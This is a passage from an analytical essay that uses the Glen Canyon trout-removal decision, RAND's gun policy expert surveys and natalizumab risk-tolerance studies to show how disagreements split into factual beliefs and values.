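That changes the result of the swap test. With the Hopi probability of 0.463, the Park Service should narrowly prefer to leave the trout alone, but with the panel's 0.653, it should prefer removal by a comfortable margin. So at least one party had a practical reason to care who was right about the trout, even though the group as a whole, represented by its average, did not. An assistant that ran this calculation only on averages would wrongly tell the Park Service that the science made no difference to its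 choice.

### Where the probabilities came from

Opinions about the hypotheses narrowed during the second workshop, after scientists had presented the evidence. But five of the eight parties adopted the panel's figure for trout, and it's hard to know whether they believed it. The Zuni, for example, had helped the Hopi and the Park Service design a plan based on the explicit assumption that trout were *not* significantly limiting the chub, yet their representative then entered the panel's figure of 0.653. The representative may have found the evidence persuasive, or may have thought it reasonable to defer to the panel in someone else's calculation.

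Among the parties that departed from the panel, the Hopi took the bottom of the panel's average range for the trout hypothesis. The Western Area Power Administration, which sells the dam's electricity, took the top of the range for all three hypotheses. High flows can exceed what the dam's turbines can use, so an agency that sells power has a motive to believe that high flows help trout and that trout hurt chub. Some of the flow changes that might control trout would also have increased power production. This pattern fits motivational bias but doesn't establish it, since someone with no stake could have read the evidence the same way.

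The panel wasn't entirely separate from the weighting, because four of its eight members worked for agencies that also took part in it. The members came from federal and state agencies and one consulting firm, and none came from a Tribe. Seven of them gave a figure for the trout hypothesis. Their best guesses ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, all above 0.33, which supports the choice of removal. Runge and colleagues also point out that the panel's average 80% range, 0.463 to 0.780, excludes 0.33. That is weaker support than it sounds, because averaging the ends of the ranges hides the differences between experts, and two of the seven had ranges that included 0.33.

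### Values that could not be scored one at a time

Adding up weighted scores works only if people can judge each objective without knowing how a plan does on the others. Decision analysts call this condition preferential independence. It is reasonable for objectives like electricity and the trout catch, because more of either is better however much there is of the other.

A weighted sum failed to capture the Tribes' objectives. According to the Tribal representatives, taking life may be appropriate if it serves to sustain other life. On this view, killing a trout that feeds someone, or that would otherwise have eaten endangered fish, is a different act from killing a trout and throwing it away. A weighted sum deducts the same amount for killing in both cases and gives separate credit for any good that follows, but the Tribes' view was that a good enough purpose can make the killing itself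 acceptable.

One objective was to avoid taking life. The Zuni and Navajo representatives gave every plan a zero on it, because every plan, even no action, involved killing some trout in the tributary. The Hopi representative read the scale differently and gave full marks to plans that took a minimum of life. The Zuni had put nearly a tenth of their total weight (0.093) on this objective, more than on any other cultural objective, and had chosen to use only their own cultural scores. Because they scored every plan zero on it, that weight had no effect on their ranking.

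The plan that the Zuni, Hopi and Park Service designed together also did badly, ranking third from last out of 13 on both the Zuni's own numbers and the Hopi's. Either it served their goals poorly or the scores left out part of what they wanted from it. Runge and colleagues describe the Tribal scores as placeholders and acknowledge that the cultural objectives may not have had as much influence as they should have. Some of the Tribes with a stake in the matter attended only part of the workshops, and a representative's scores are not a Tribe's official position.

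Beliefs are even harder to separate from values because, on the Tribes' view as Runge and colleagues describe it, whether killing trout is legitimate depends partly on whether it benefits the chub, which is what the trout hypothesis is about. If trout are harmless, removal is worse than wasteful, because the fish died for nothing in a sacred place. The cultural scores did not reflect this, since they were the same whether or not the hypothesis was true.

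A rough calculation suggests that a penalty for needless removal could matter. Suppose the penalty, which includes the disturbance to the Canyon, should lower removal's score by another 0.08 in the world where trout are harmless. That is less than half of the average weight on cultural objectives. Taking no action would then beat removal by 0.189 in that world instead of 0.109, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.33 to about 0.46, almost exactly the Hopi figure. The value of settling whether trout are harmful would rise from 0.038 to 0.066. Moving the fish alive would avoid some of this penalty, which helps explain why the choice between live and lethal removal was so important to the Tribes.

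It may also explain an argument about research. Many participants wanted learning to count as a goal in itself. The analysts resisted, arguing that the Bureau had to make a management decision and that information is useful only if it could change that decision. Some Tribes later complained that the workshops had paid too little attention to whether removal was needed at all. The analysts' principle is sound, but it gives the right answer only if the scores are right. Someone who thinks it is seriously wrong to kill thousands of animals without knowing whether it helps has a good reason to want to know first, and the scores left out that reason.

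### An untested assumption

The analysts examined three uncertainties, but not whether upstream removal would work. In their model, the biologists assumed that catching trout below Lees Ferry, which nobody had tried, would greatly reduce the number reaching the chub.

The published scores allow a rough check. Another of the 13 plans was to kill trout only at the confluence, and it scored 0.402 with average weights and the panel's probabilities. If the upstream work achieved nothing, lethal upstream removal would amount to that plan with extra expense, so it would score 0.402 at best. No action scores 0.501. Upstream removal therefore needs a probability of at least

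$$\frac{0.501-0.402}{0.606-0.402}\approx 0.49$$

of working in order to be the better bet. This is a demanding requirement for an untested method. It is too pessimistic in one respect, since managers could stop if the first few trips failed. But it means that the choice of removal was robust to disagreement about the question everyone had been arguing about, and much less robust on a question that nobody had put to the panel.

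The final round also lacked any plan that controlled trout purely by changing the flow of water, because the analysts had dropped those plans after an early round of scoring. Several Tribal representatives said this method would fit their values better than catching the trout, because it is closer to a natural process. The flow plans that remained included removal too, so they scored badly on the cultural objectives. Runge and colleagues concede that a purely flow-based plan might have scored much higher on those objectives.

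### What the Bureau did

In December 2011 the Bureau proposed a ten-year plan built around upstream removal. It described this as the top-ranked plan from the workshops, but that plan called for killing the trout. The Bureau chose instead to move them alive, as in the runner-up, which had scored 0.003 lower on average. Crews would kill trout only if that failed, and someone would have to use the dead fish. They would work at the sacred confluence only if monitoring showed that the chub needed it.

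The plan also addressed both of the main unknowns. The Bureau would start with two trial trips upstream, rather than the full ten a year, to see whether they reduced the number of trout moving downstream. Meanwhile, it would study how much trout were limiting the chub, and it would hold a scientific review in 2014. The Department of the Interior told Congress that it had signed a decision on the control of non-native fish. In National Parks Traveler's *Interior Department Eyes Removal Of Non-Native Trout From Colorado River* (2012), Nikolai Lash of the Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, called live removal a "Band-aid" and argued that crews could catch perhaps tens of thousands of an estimated million fish.

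Within months, a fish disease put the compromise at risk. In August 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation (2012) reported that whirling disease, which attacks trout and their relatives, had appeared in Glen Canyon at rates not seen before. Moving live trout to other waters could spread it, and the agreement with the Tribes depended on doing so. The workshop analysis had rated this risk only as medium, on the assumption that the disease was uncommon. So a fact outside the three hypotheses threatened live removal, the part of the plan that had made it acceptable to people with different values. Fortunately, the chub were doing well enough that the trigger for removal at the confluence had not been met.

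Later research gave the trout hypothesis some support. Yackulic, Korman and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring species interactions through joint mark–recapture analysis*, followed tagged fish from 2009 to 2016 and found that young chub survived less well when there were more trout, although water temperature and turbidity mattered too. This doesn't fully vindicate the panel, because the workshop model allowed for only two possibilities: no effect, or a steep one that would almost certainly push the chub below 6,000 adults if nobody acted. A moderate effect would fall between the two columns of scores, so the case for removal would be weaker than under the steep effect.

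Evidence of this kind did not end the conflict over killing fish. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Expanded Non-Native Aquatic Species Management Plan Environmental Assessment* (2019) still sets Tribal concerns about the taking of life against flexibility to protect native fish. By 2024 the threat had changed to smallmouth bass, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation releases environmental analysis on combating nonnative fish in Colorado River* (2024) is about using water releases from the dam to stop their spread.

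### The larger analysis of 2015

Federal agencies used the same approach again to decide how to release water from the dam over the long term, a much bigger decision. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Decision analysis to support development of the Glen Canyon Dam long-term experimental…* (2015) compares 19 strategies on 18 measures. This time no single alternative suited everyone. Parties that valued hydropower highly favored one, those that cared most about restoring natural processes such as beach building favored another, and the rest favored a third.

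Of the scientific uncertainties the analysts tested, only the long-term pattern of water flowing into the system affected these rankings, and only slightly. In 2010, the parties differed in both values and beliefs, but nearly all of them could accept upstream removal. In 2015, people who accepted the same science would still have chosen different strategies because they weighted the goals differently, so more research on the tested questions would have done little to help them agree.

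That conclusion depends on who took part and what the analysts could measure. The government invited 27 agencies, Tribes and other organizations to give weights, and only 14 did. The 18 measures covered 8 of the 12 goals the agencies had set for the river, because the analysts had no usable numbers for the other four. A party that cared most about one of those four could not express that through the weights, and readers of the results could not tell whether it had stayed away for that reason.

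## Gun policy experts and the RAND surveys

At Glen Canyon, the analysts asked each party directly how much it valued each objective. In its work on American gun policy, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, instead inferred people's values from their opinions of particular laws. Its researchers concluded that experts who disagreed about almost every law wanted much the same things from gun policy, and differed mainly about what the laws would do. That conclusion depends on the experts' estimates of the laws' effects being sincere and purely factual, and there are reasons to doubt both.

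### Two camps

*The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* (Smart, Morral and Schell, 2021) combines surveys from 2016 and 2020. The 173 respondents were mostly academics who study gun policy and people nominated by advocacy or professional groups. Respondents estimated how 19 policies would affect ten outcomes. For eight outcomes, such as firearm homicides, firearm suicides and participation in hunting, they gave a percentage change. For the other two, the right to bear arms and individuals' privacy, they used a seven-point scale from "major threat" to "major protection". They also rated each policy overall, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

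A clustering method then used only the experts' overall ratings to sort them into 26 who favored permissive gun laws and 147 who favored restrictive ones, with almost no ambiguous cases. The sample wasn't representative, so these numbers don't show how common each view is. The median rating of a ban on selling assault weapons and high-capacity magazines was 1 in the permissive camp and 5 in the restrictive camp, the largest gap the scale allows.

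Their estimates of effects were less opposed. The two medians pointed in opposite directions for only six of the 190 combinations of policy and outcome. More often, one camp expected a change and the other expected none. For universal background checks, the restrictive median was 10% fewer firearm homicides and the permissive median was no change. Stand-your-ground laws, which let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat, were an exception, with a restrictive median of 5% more firearm homicides and a permissive median of 5% fewer.

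The camps also disagreed about whether guns protect people. The median permissive expert thought that legally acquiring a handgun lowers the owner's risk of being murdered by 25%, while the median restrictive expert thought it raises the risk by 10%.

### Inferring weights from ratings

Suppose an expert judges a law by a weighted sum, as Hammond and Adelman judged bullets in Denver. Write $x_j$ for the effect she expects on outcome $j$ and $w_j$ for her weight on it:

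$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j x_j$$

Researchers can see her estimates and her overall rating, but not her weights. They can infer the weights with a regression, which finds the ones that best reproduce the ratings. Smart and colleagues used a regression designed for ordered ratings, in which a higher score makes a higher rating more likely.

If the two camps have the same values, one set of weights should predict both camps' ratings, and all of their disagreement about laws should come from the $x_j$. If permissive experts care much more about gun rights and restrictive experts care much more about homicides, a single set should do badly. To check, the researchers fitted a second model that let the weights vary by camp:

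$$\text{score}=\sum_j (w_j + d_j c)\,x_j$$

Here $c$ is about −0.85 for a permissive expert and 0.15 for a restrictive one, so $d_j$ is the gap between the camps' weights on outcome $j$. The first model leaves out the $d_j$, so it does not use an expert's camp. Both models cap each percentage effect at 5% in either direction, because that version predicted the ratings best.

| Fit to the overall ratings | One set of weights | Weights vary by camp |
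|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and actual ratings, all experts | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Same, permissive experts | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Same, restrictive experts | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Predictions exactly right | 60% | 60% |
| Predictions within one point | 92% | 93% |
| Variance explained | 76% | 77% |

The shared weights do nearly as well as the separate ones. Firearm homicides have the largest weight. When an expert expected a law to raise them by an extra 3.3 percentage points (one standard deviation), the odds of a higher rating were 0.27 times what they would otherwise have been. Firearm suicides come next, at 0.55, followed by privacy. The right to bear arms ranks only seventh.

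Smart and colleagues conclude that different beliefs about the laws' effects explain the disagreement over laws "almost exclusively". Morral, Schell and Tankard (2018) reached the same conclusion in the report's first edition, with only 16 permissive experts. The later sample of 26 is still small, but Smart and colleagues point out that their model explained more than 75% of the variance in each camp's ratings, which leaves limited room for hidden differences in values.

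### The weights did differ

The model with separate weights fits clearly better by the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure on which lower scores are better. It scores 4,452.5, including the penalty for its ten extra coefficients, against 4,539.3 for the model with shared weights. The difference of 87 is very large, but the calculation treats every rating as independent even though each expert supplied about 14 of them. Smart and colleagues accept that the improvement is statistically significant but consider it unimportant in practice.

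Readers can calculate each camp's weights from the published coefficients. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the right to bear arms (about 1.2 points on the seven-point scale) multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.3 among permissive experts and by about 1.0 among restrictive experts, meaning it made no difference to the restrictive group. A one-standard-deviation fall in firearm homicides multiplied the odds by about 1.9 among permissive experts and 3.8 among restrictive experts. These differences in values are substantial, and most people would have guessed them.

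Separate weights for permissive experts on privacy and the right to bear arms add so little to the predictions partly because the median restrictive expert thought that none of the 19 policies would affect the right to bear arms. If an expert expects no policy to change an outcome, her weight on it can't affect her ratings, so the regression can't estimate that weight well. The shared model also makes up for the missing separate weights by raising the odds ratio for privacy from 1.46 to 1.70 and the one for the right to bear arms from 1.12 to 1.24. Since permissive experts saw threats to both where restrictive experts mostly saw none, these larger shared weights separate the camps almost as well as a separate permissive weight would.

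The result also depends on the order of the comparison. Adding camp after beliefs, which raises the figure from 76% to 77%, attributes to beliefs everything that beliefs and camp could each explain. A model given only the policy and the expert's camp would presumably also do very well, because RAND defined the camps by these same ratings. Adding beliefs to that model would improve it by much less than 76 points. Similarly, in the dispute where Anna's loss ratio was 5 and Ben's was 2, the split depended on whose position the adviser started from.

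Missing data are a further problem, because RAND kept the survey short by giving many respondents only some of the questions. For the average effect, 60 experts gave an estimate and a statistical procedure filled in the rest. It could supply as many as four of the ten estimates behind a rating. The procedure used the expert's camp and overall rating but, as Smart and colleagues describe it, assumed the same relationship between ratings and effects in both camps. That assumption would tend to make the camps' weights look more alike than they were.

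### Estimates that follow from preferences

A high correlation between estimates and ratings doesn't show which came first. If every expert decided whether to support a law out of loyalty to a political group, and then reported that the laws she supports save lives, permissive experts would say that permitless carry reduces homicides, and restrictive experts would say that background checks do. A regression would show both camps favoring laws they expect to reduce homicides, and would give homicides a large shared weight, even though homicides hadn't affected anyone's decision.

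Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "equally consistent" with experts bending their estimates to match the policies they prefer. The survey contains some hints about whether experts do this, and a later section describes experiments on motivated belief.

First, the camps rarely saw trade-offs. The median permissive expert did not expect any of the 19 policies to increase firearm suicides, firearm homicides or mass shootings, and the median restrictive expert did not think any of them would harm the right to bear arms. One exception was stand-your-ground laws, which the median restrictive expert expected to increase legal defensive gun use by 10%, twice the permissive figure. But if experts formed their beliefs independently of their preferences, we would expect more of them to think that a law works and oppose it anyway.

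Members of the public sometimes think this way. Smart and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Kleck, Gertz and Bratton found that many people favored gun controls they did not expect to reduce crime, and that others opposed controls they expected to work. Smart and colleagues reply that such studies asked about only one or two outcomes, so people may have had other effects in mind. This explanation is reasonable, and their longer list of outcomes is an improvement.

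The 5% cap is another hint. If experts rated laws by adding up the expected benefits, someone who expected 15% fewer mass shootings should have a stronger reason to support a law than someone who expected 5% fewer. Yet the model predicted ratings best when it treated those estimates as equal. We would see this if experts first decided whether they liked a law and then picked a number on the side of zero that matched their opinion. The five-point rating scale could also explain it, because experts could not rate a law higher than "very good".

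Smart and colleagues argue that even if some experts skew their estimates, good evidence on deaths could still sway public opinion, because both camps evidently agree that reducing deaths is an acceptable reason for a gun law. This is plausible, and it resembles Mazur's case for settling the facts about power lines. But agreement about which arguments are acceptable in public doesn't show that the experts themselves would change their minds if they learned they were wrong about homicides.

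### Rights as outcomes

Even sincere answers may reflect values as well as factual beliefs. One of the 19 policies is a $25 tax on each firearm and a 25% tax on ammunition. The median permissive expert called this a major threat to the right to bear arms, while the median restrictive expert said it had no impact. They could agree on how many fewer guns people would buy and still give these answers, because they disagree about what the right protects and how serious it is to burden that right. The regression still treats their answers as different beliefs about the tax's effects.

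The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For each outcome, we take the difference between the camps' median estimates, apply the 5% cap, and multiply by the shared weight. The sum is the gap in support that the model predicts between two typical experts, one from each camp. The table shows how much each kind of outcome contributes to that gap.

| Policy | Firearm deaths | Rights and privacy | Other outcomes |
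|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-your-ground law | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Universal background checks | 62% | 22% | 16% |
| Limit of one handgun purchase a month | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| Assault weapons ban | 49% | 37% | 13% |
| Firearm and ammunition taxes | 27% | 55% | 17% |

"Firearm deaths" includes mass shootings. The percentages are rounded, and they are approximate because a set of medians doesn't describe any actual expert, but they vary widely between policies. The dispute over stand-your-ground laws is almost entirely about whether they cause or prevent deaths, a question research could settle. More than half of the predicted gap over gun taxes comes from two outcomes that mix facts with values. RAND has posted its data and code, so anyone could check these percentages properly by refitting the model without those outcomes.

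Privacy is arguably the more factual of the two, because a law that records every gun sale gives the government more information about gun owners. The median restrictive expert called that law a minimal threat to privacy, but whether a threat is "minimal" or "major" is partly a judgment about how much privacy matters. Researchers could instead ask what information the government would hold, who could see it, and how likely a court is to strike down the law. Experts could disagree about any of these without judging how much the answers matter.

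The same outcomes cause trouble when people look for a compromise. RAND's *Gun Policy Expert-Opinion Tool* shows how each camp would expect a chosen combination of laws to change the outcomes. One package would expand mental health prohibitions on gun ownership, penalize owners who leave guns where children can get them, and fund the prosecution of banned people who try to buy guns. The permissive camp's median estimates are that adopting the package in every state would reduce firearm homicides by 9% and firearm suicides by 10%. The restrictive camp's are 13% and 15%. Both camps' median ratings of all three laws were neutral or better, so the package looks like a promising basis for agreement.

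But when a user selects more than one law, the tool gives combined results only for the eight percentage outcomes. It leaves out rights and privacy because Smart and colleagues had no good way of adding up threats measured on a seven-point scale. By their median ratings, permissive experts expected the mental health law alone to moderately threaten both. A negotiator using the tool would see the package's benefits and some drawbacks, such as less defensive gun use, but would miss what might well be the permissive side's main objection.

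### Two questions about substitution

For the percentage outcomes, the surveys asked about *firearm* homicides, but a law that prevents a shooting doesn't save a life if the killer uses a knife instead. For this reason, another survey of researchers, published by the Cato Institute (2019), asked about overall murder rates.

In 2016, RAND asked how many of the people a policy stopped from killing themselves with a gun would kill themselves another way, and asked a similar question about homicides. In 2020, it asked how the number of non-firearm deaths would change if a law prevented 100 firearm deaths. In the new wording, RAND mentioned that the number could rise if people switched weapons, or fall, for example if fewer shootings led to less retaliation.

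| Median answer, per 100 firearm deaths prevented | Permissive | Restrictive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, homicides | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 2016, suicides | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 2020, homicides | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| 2020, suicides | 50 | 4 | 46 |

Based on the 2016 answers, a permissive expert would expect preventing 100 firearm homicides to save 10 lives, and a restrictive expert would expect it to save 80. This disagreement about substitution would lead the restrictive expert to value a successful gun law eight times as much as the permissive expert, even if both cared equally about every life. Based on the 2020 answers, the figures are 75 and 98, so the disagreement is much smaller.

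The answers could in principle be consistent, because the 2016 question was about what individuals would do, while the 2020 question included indirect effects on everyone else. But to get from 90 to 25, a permissive expert would have to think that preventing 100 firearm homicides also prevents 65 other homicides, for example by reducing retaliation. It seems more likely that the 2016 question made people think about determined killers finding another weapon, and that the 2020 question led them to more moderate answers because its scale was centered on zero and it reminded them that the number could fall.

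Only 15 permissive experts answered the 2020 questions, and the middle half of their answers on homicide ranged from 0 to 90. Smart and colleagues rightly say that the changes in wording and respondents rule out strong conclusions. Since 58 people took both surveys, comparing each person's answers would help show how much of the difference between the surveys was due to the wording.

In either case, a person's answer to one question is weak evidence of a stable belief. An assistant that asked the 2016 question might tell two people that substitution was their main disagreement, while one that asked the 2020 question might tell them to look for a different source. It would be safer to ask in several ways and check whether their answers still differ. In the RAND surveys, permissive experts expected more substitution both times, but the gap between the groups for homicides shrank by two thirds.

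Substitution also makes it harder to infer the experts' values. Someone who thinks that most prevented shootings become stabbings has reason to care less about *firearm* homicides, even if she cares as much as anyone about murder. The smaller weight that permissive experts put on firearm homicides might therefore reflect a factual belief. This explanation fails for suicides, because permissive experts expected even more substitution there, but their estimated weight on firearm suicides was larger than that of restrictive experts.

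### The evidence since 2020

RAND recommended more research, and more has since been done. Its 2020 review had already found six rigorous estimates of how stand-your-ground laws affect firearm homicides. All six were increases, with a median of 7%, close to the 5% increase that the restrictive camp expected and contrary to the 5% reduction that the permissive camp expected. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023) reports supportive evidence that firearm violence is increased by stand-your-ground laws and by "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to grant a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets set criteria.

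RAND (2026) ended its gun policy project in January with a final review of 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND was more confident than before that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, including *total* homicides. The result for total homicides matters to the dispute because a fall would mean that killings by other means did not cancel out the drop in gun killings. In the surveys, the median estimate among permissive experts was that a licensing law would not change firearm homicides.

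RAND's closing announcement does not mention a third survey, so there is no direct measure of whether the experts have changed their estimates. One gun-rights group's reaction suggests that some people on the permissive side have not changed their views. The Second Amendment Foundation was among the organizations RAND had asked to nominate experts. In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*, written for the foundation, Williams dismisses the final review because a philanthropy he considers anti-gun paid for it, and he does not discuss any of the individual studies. He lists "the government should be able to order you to lock up your guns" as one of its major findings. RAND found in 2023 that laws on keeping guns from children reduce firearm deaths and injuries among the young. Williams treats a claim about what a law does as a demand for the law, so for him accepting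 the evidence would mean accepting the policy.

One advocate's article is weak evidence about the 26 permissive experts, some of whom may have found the new studies convincing. The restrictive experts have also had an easier test, because most of these findings supported what they already believed. A harder test would be strong evidence that an assault weapons ban does little to prevent mass shootings, since their median estimate was a 15% reduction. In 2021, Smart and colleagues described the evidence on such bans as slight or nonexistent.

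## Natalizumab: a multiple sclerosis drug with a rare fatal risk

RAND's experts supplied both the estimates and the ratings, so a respondent's opinion of a law could influence both. Separating beliefs from preferences is easier in drug regulation, at least in principle. Trials and case reports show how often a drug helps or harms, and patients can say how much harm they would risk for the benefit. Researchers studied both questions for natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, and found that both answers vary greatly from patient to patient.

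In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages the insulation around nerves. Most patients have attacks, called relapses, followed by partial or full recovery, but disability tends to build up over the years. Natalizumab, a monthly infusion, keeps immune cells out of the brain. This prevents many relapses, but it also weakens the brain's defense against the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly. The virus can then cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that kills or disables many of those who get it.

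### Approval, withdrawal and return

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab on November 23, 2004. According to Relias Media's *Natalizumab Receives Accelerated FDA Approval For MS*, one-year results from a trial of 942 patients showed 66% fewer relapses than with a placebo. The FDA (2005) reported that about 1,100 patients with MS had taken the drug for a year or more by then, and that none had developed PML in the trials before approval.

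According to NEJM Clinician, the manufacturer Biogen Idec suspended all use of the drug on February 28, 2005, because two trial patients had PML. One had died and the other was severely disabled. They had taken the drug for 36 and 28 months, according to slides from the National Academies, so one-year data could hardly have revealed the problem. A third case soon emerged in a patient with Crohn's disease, whose death doctors had attributed to a brain tumor.

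Researchers then checked people who had already taken natalizumab and found no further cases. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring the drug back, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The FDA (2006) agreed on June 5, but restricted distribution and reserved the drug for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. The European Union approved it on June 27 for highly active disease.

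The search for more cases provided evidence about how likely PML is. But *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* (Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) attributes the drug's return in the United States to patient demand, which reflects how much risk people would accept. Regulators could respond to both without stating an acceptable rate of PML.

### How likely is PML?

The first estimate, 1 case per 1,000 patients after 17.9 months of treatment, was based on three cases in over 4,500 person-years, which implies about 3,000 patients. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, allowing only for chance. The two patients with MS had also been taking interferon, another MS drug, so European regulators considered PML only a potential risk of natalizumab on its own.

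That hope proved wrong. *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues, 2012) reported 212 cases of the disease, known as PML, among 99,571 patients by February 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reported 566 cases by June 2015 and an estimate of 3.96 per 1,000. The estimates rose partly because patients had been on the drug for longer, and the risk increases after two years. The question "How likely is PML?" is vague, like the claims about power lines that Mazur tried to make more precise, because the answer depends on the length of treatment.

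The risk also depends on the patient. The neurologist Robert Fox told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab was "a different drug for different patients". A blood test can detect antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. Bloomgren and colleagues had pre-diagnosis blood samples from 54 of the patients who developed PML, and all 54 had the antibodies. Among patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken immune-suppressing drugs, and had been on natalizumab for 25 to 48 months, the risk was about 11 per 1,000. Among patients without the antibodies, it was at most 0.09 per 1,000.

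### How much risk would patients accept?

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between two hypothetical options that differ in several respects, and researchers infer from the choices how much each respect matters. For a drug, they can then calculate the maximum acceptable risk, the point at which the danger exactly cancels the benefit. If a benefit adds $g$ to a person's utility and each percentage point of risk subtracts $c$, that point is

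$$R_{\max}=\frac{g}{c}$$

Researchers gave 651 people with MS a series of such choices. The delay before disability got worse mattered most to them. On average, they would accept a 0.38% annual risk of death or disability from PML in return for cutting relapses from four to one and extending that delay from three years to five. That risk, 3.8 per 1,000 each year, is well above the first estimate of 1 per 1,000 over about a year and a half.

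The antibody test would change this answer for some patients. The highest-risk group has 11 cases per 1,000 over roughly two years, or about 5.5 per 1,000 a year, so a patient in that group with these average preferences should stop taking the drug. A patient without antibodies should have no hesitation about taking it. The comparison is rough because the hypothetical benefits differ from those measured in natalizumab's trials.

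Another survey gave very different results. Cleveland Clinic's *A window into patients' perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies* describes the survey, which asked people with MS what risks they would tolerate. The median acceptable risk of PML was 1 in 1,000,000, according to *A survey of risk tolerance to multiple sclerosis therapies*, and at least a quarter said no risk of it was acceptable. Taken literally, these answers mean that at least half of these people would have to refuse natalizumab even if they didn't have the antibodies. Yet nearly 100,000 people had taken it by 2012.

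The samples differed, and people with very active disease have more reason to take a risk. But a gap of more than three thousandfold probably also reflects differences in the questions. Someone asked to name a tolerable chance of a brain infection can say "none" without thinking about the relapses the drug could prevent. A choice experiment is more informative because it makes people consider both the infection and the relapses. However, the formula above assumes that each extra bit of risk matters equally, and people often give much more weight to the step from zero risk to a tiny risk.

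Even choice experiments produce different results about what matters most to patients. In *Patient centered decision making*, a study of patients surveyed in 2012 and 2013, the risk of severe side effects had the biggest influence. Such rankings depend on the range of risks and benefits offered, for the same reason that swing weights do. An assistant that cited either 0.38% or one in a million as "what patients accept" would greatly overstate how reliable that number is.

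### Patients and their neurologists

Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues (2010), in *Risk perception in natalizumab-treated multiple sclerosis patients and their neurologists*, compared patients and neurologists directly, using a questionnaire instead of a choice experiment. They gave 69 patients and 66 neurologists in Germany the same three-page leaflet about PML. The patients then said at what risk they would stop the drug themselves, and the neurologists said at what risk they would stop it for their patients.

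| Would stop at a PML risk of | Patients | Neurologists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 or lower | 17% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 48% |
| Only above 1 in 100 | 29% | 3% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the general danger of PML. Patients thought MS was a worse disease, and on one measure they expected more from the drug. But neither belief correlated with the risk a person would accept, so Heesen and colleagues conclude that the difference in risk tolerance was genuine.

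That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. All but five of the patients were already taking natalizumab, so the sample left out most people who had considered the risk and declined the drug. Doctors may also feel a responsibility for harming a patient that patients don't feel when they take a risk themselves. Beliefs still mattered to patients' plans, since their wish to continue treatment correlated more strongly with how high they thought their own risk was (−0.70) than with how much risk they would accept (0.38). They also rated their own risk well below the general risk, which might be wishful thinking.

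Another problem is that the answer options jumped from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and all the overall estimates of PML risk above fall in that gap. Someone who chose 1 in 100 might well have stopped at 1 in 1,000 if the questionnaire had offered it. So the survey shows that patients tolerated more risk, but not how many people in either group would have stopped at the actual risk.

Still, the thresholds suggest that better evidence could reduce disagreement between people with different values. Without antibodies, a patient's risk is below 1 in 10,000, which is acceptable even to a neurologist who would stop at 2 in 10,000. In the highest-risk group, the risk is slightly over 1 in 100, a level at which 71% of the patients and 97% of the neurologists would stop. At both extremes, the test brings patients and neurologists closer to agreement without changing anyone's tolerance for risk. The difference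 in values still matters for patients whose risk falls in between.

Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues also found this difference in tolerance in a larger study, *Benefit-risk perception of natalizumab therapy in neurologists and a large cohort*, which surveyed 801 patients and 99 neurologists at 73 German centers. This time the patients rated their PML risk higher than the neurologists did, but they were still willing to accept a higher risk than the neurologists were.

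### A model with explicit weights

Nixon and colleagues tried to combine the two parts for PROTECT, a European research project that tested methods for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines. They took the drug's effects from trials and PML reports. To set the weights, they asked two representatives of the European Multiple-Sclerosis Platform, a patients' organization, to score how much it mattered to avoid each outcome.

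The simpler of their two models multiplies each weight by the change in the proportion of patients affected over two years. Compared with a placebo, and using the PML rate from after approval, it gives:

| Outcome | Weight | Change per 1,000 patients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one relapse | 3.9 | 260 fewer | +1.014 |
| Worsening disability | 5.6 | 120 fewer | +0.672 |
| Infusion reactions | 2.8 | 56 more | −0.157 |
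| Raised liver enzymes | 11.2 | 10 more | −0.112 |
| PML | 55.9 | 1.5 more | −0.084 |
| Serious herpes infections | 6.7 | 10 more | −0.067 |
| Hypersensitivity | 1.1 | 50 more | −0.055 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.211** |

The total is positive, so the drug is better than the placebo. It also scored higher than both other MS drugs in the comparison. PML, the reason for the withdrawal, counts for about half as much as infusion reactions because it is rare. With these weights, PML would have to affect about 23 patients per 1,000 before the drug became worse than the placebo.

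But the weights are hard to believe. They make one case of PML as bad as 10 cases of worsening disability, which is perhaps defensible, but also only as bad as 20 infusion reactions or about 50 flu-like reactions. According to *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, PML can kill 20% of those affected and seriously disable 40% of the survivors. Few people would call that equal to 20 infusion reactions if asked directly.

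The scoring method may explain part of this. The representatives gave PML 100 points and infusion reactions 5, which made PML 20 times worse. To say that PML was a thousand times worse, they would have had to score infusion reactions at 0.1. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that people have trouble with such large ratios and may underrate a harm they have never experienced.

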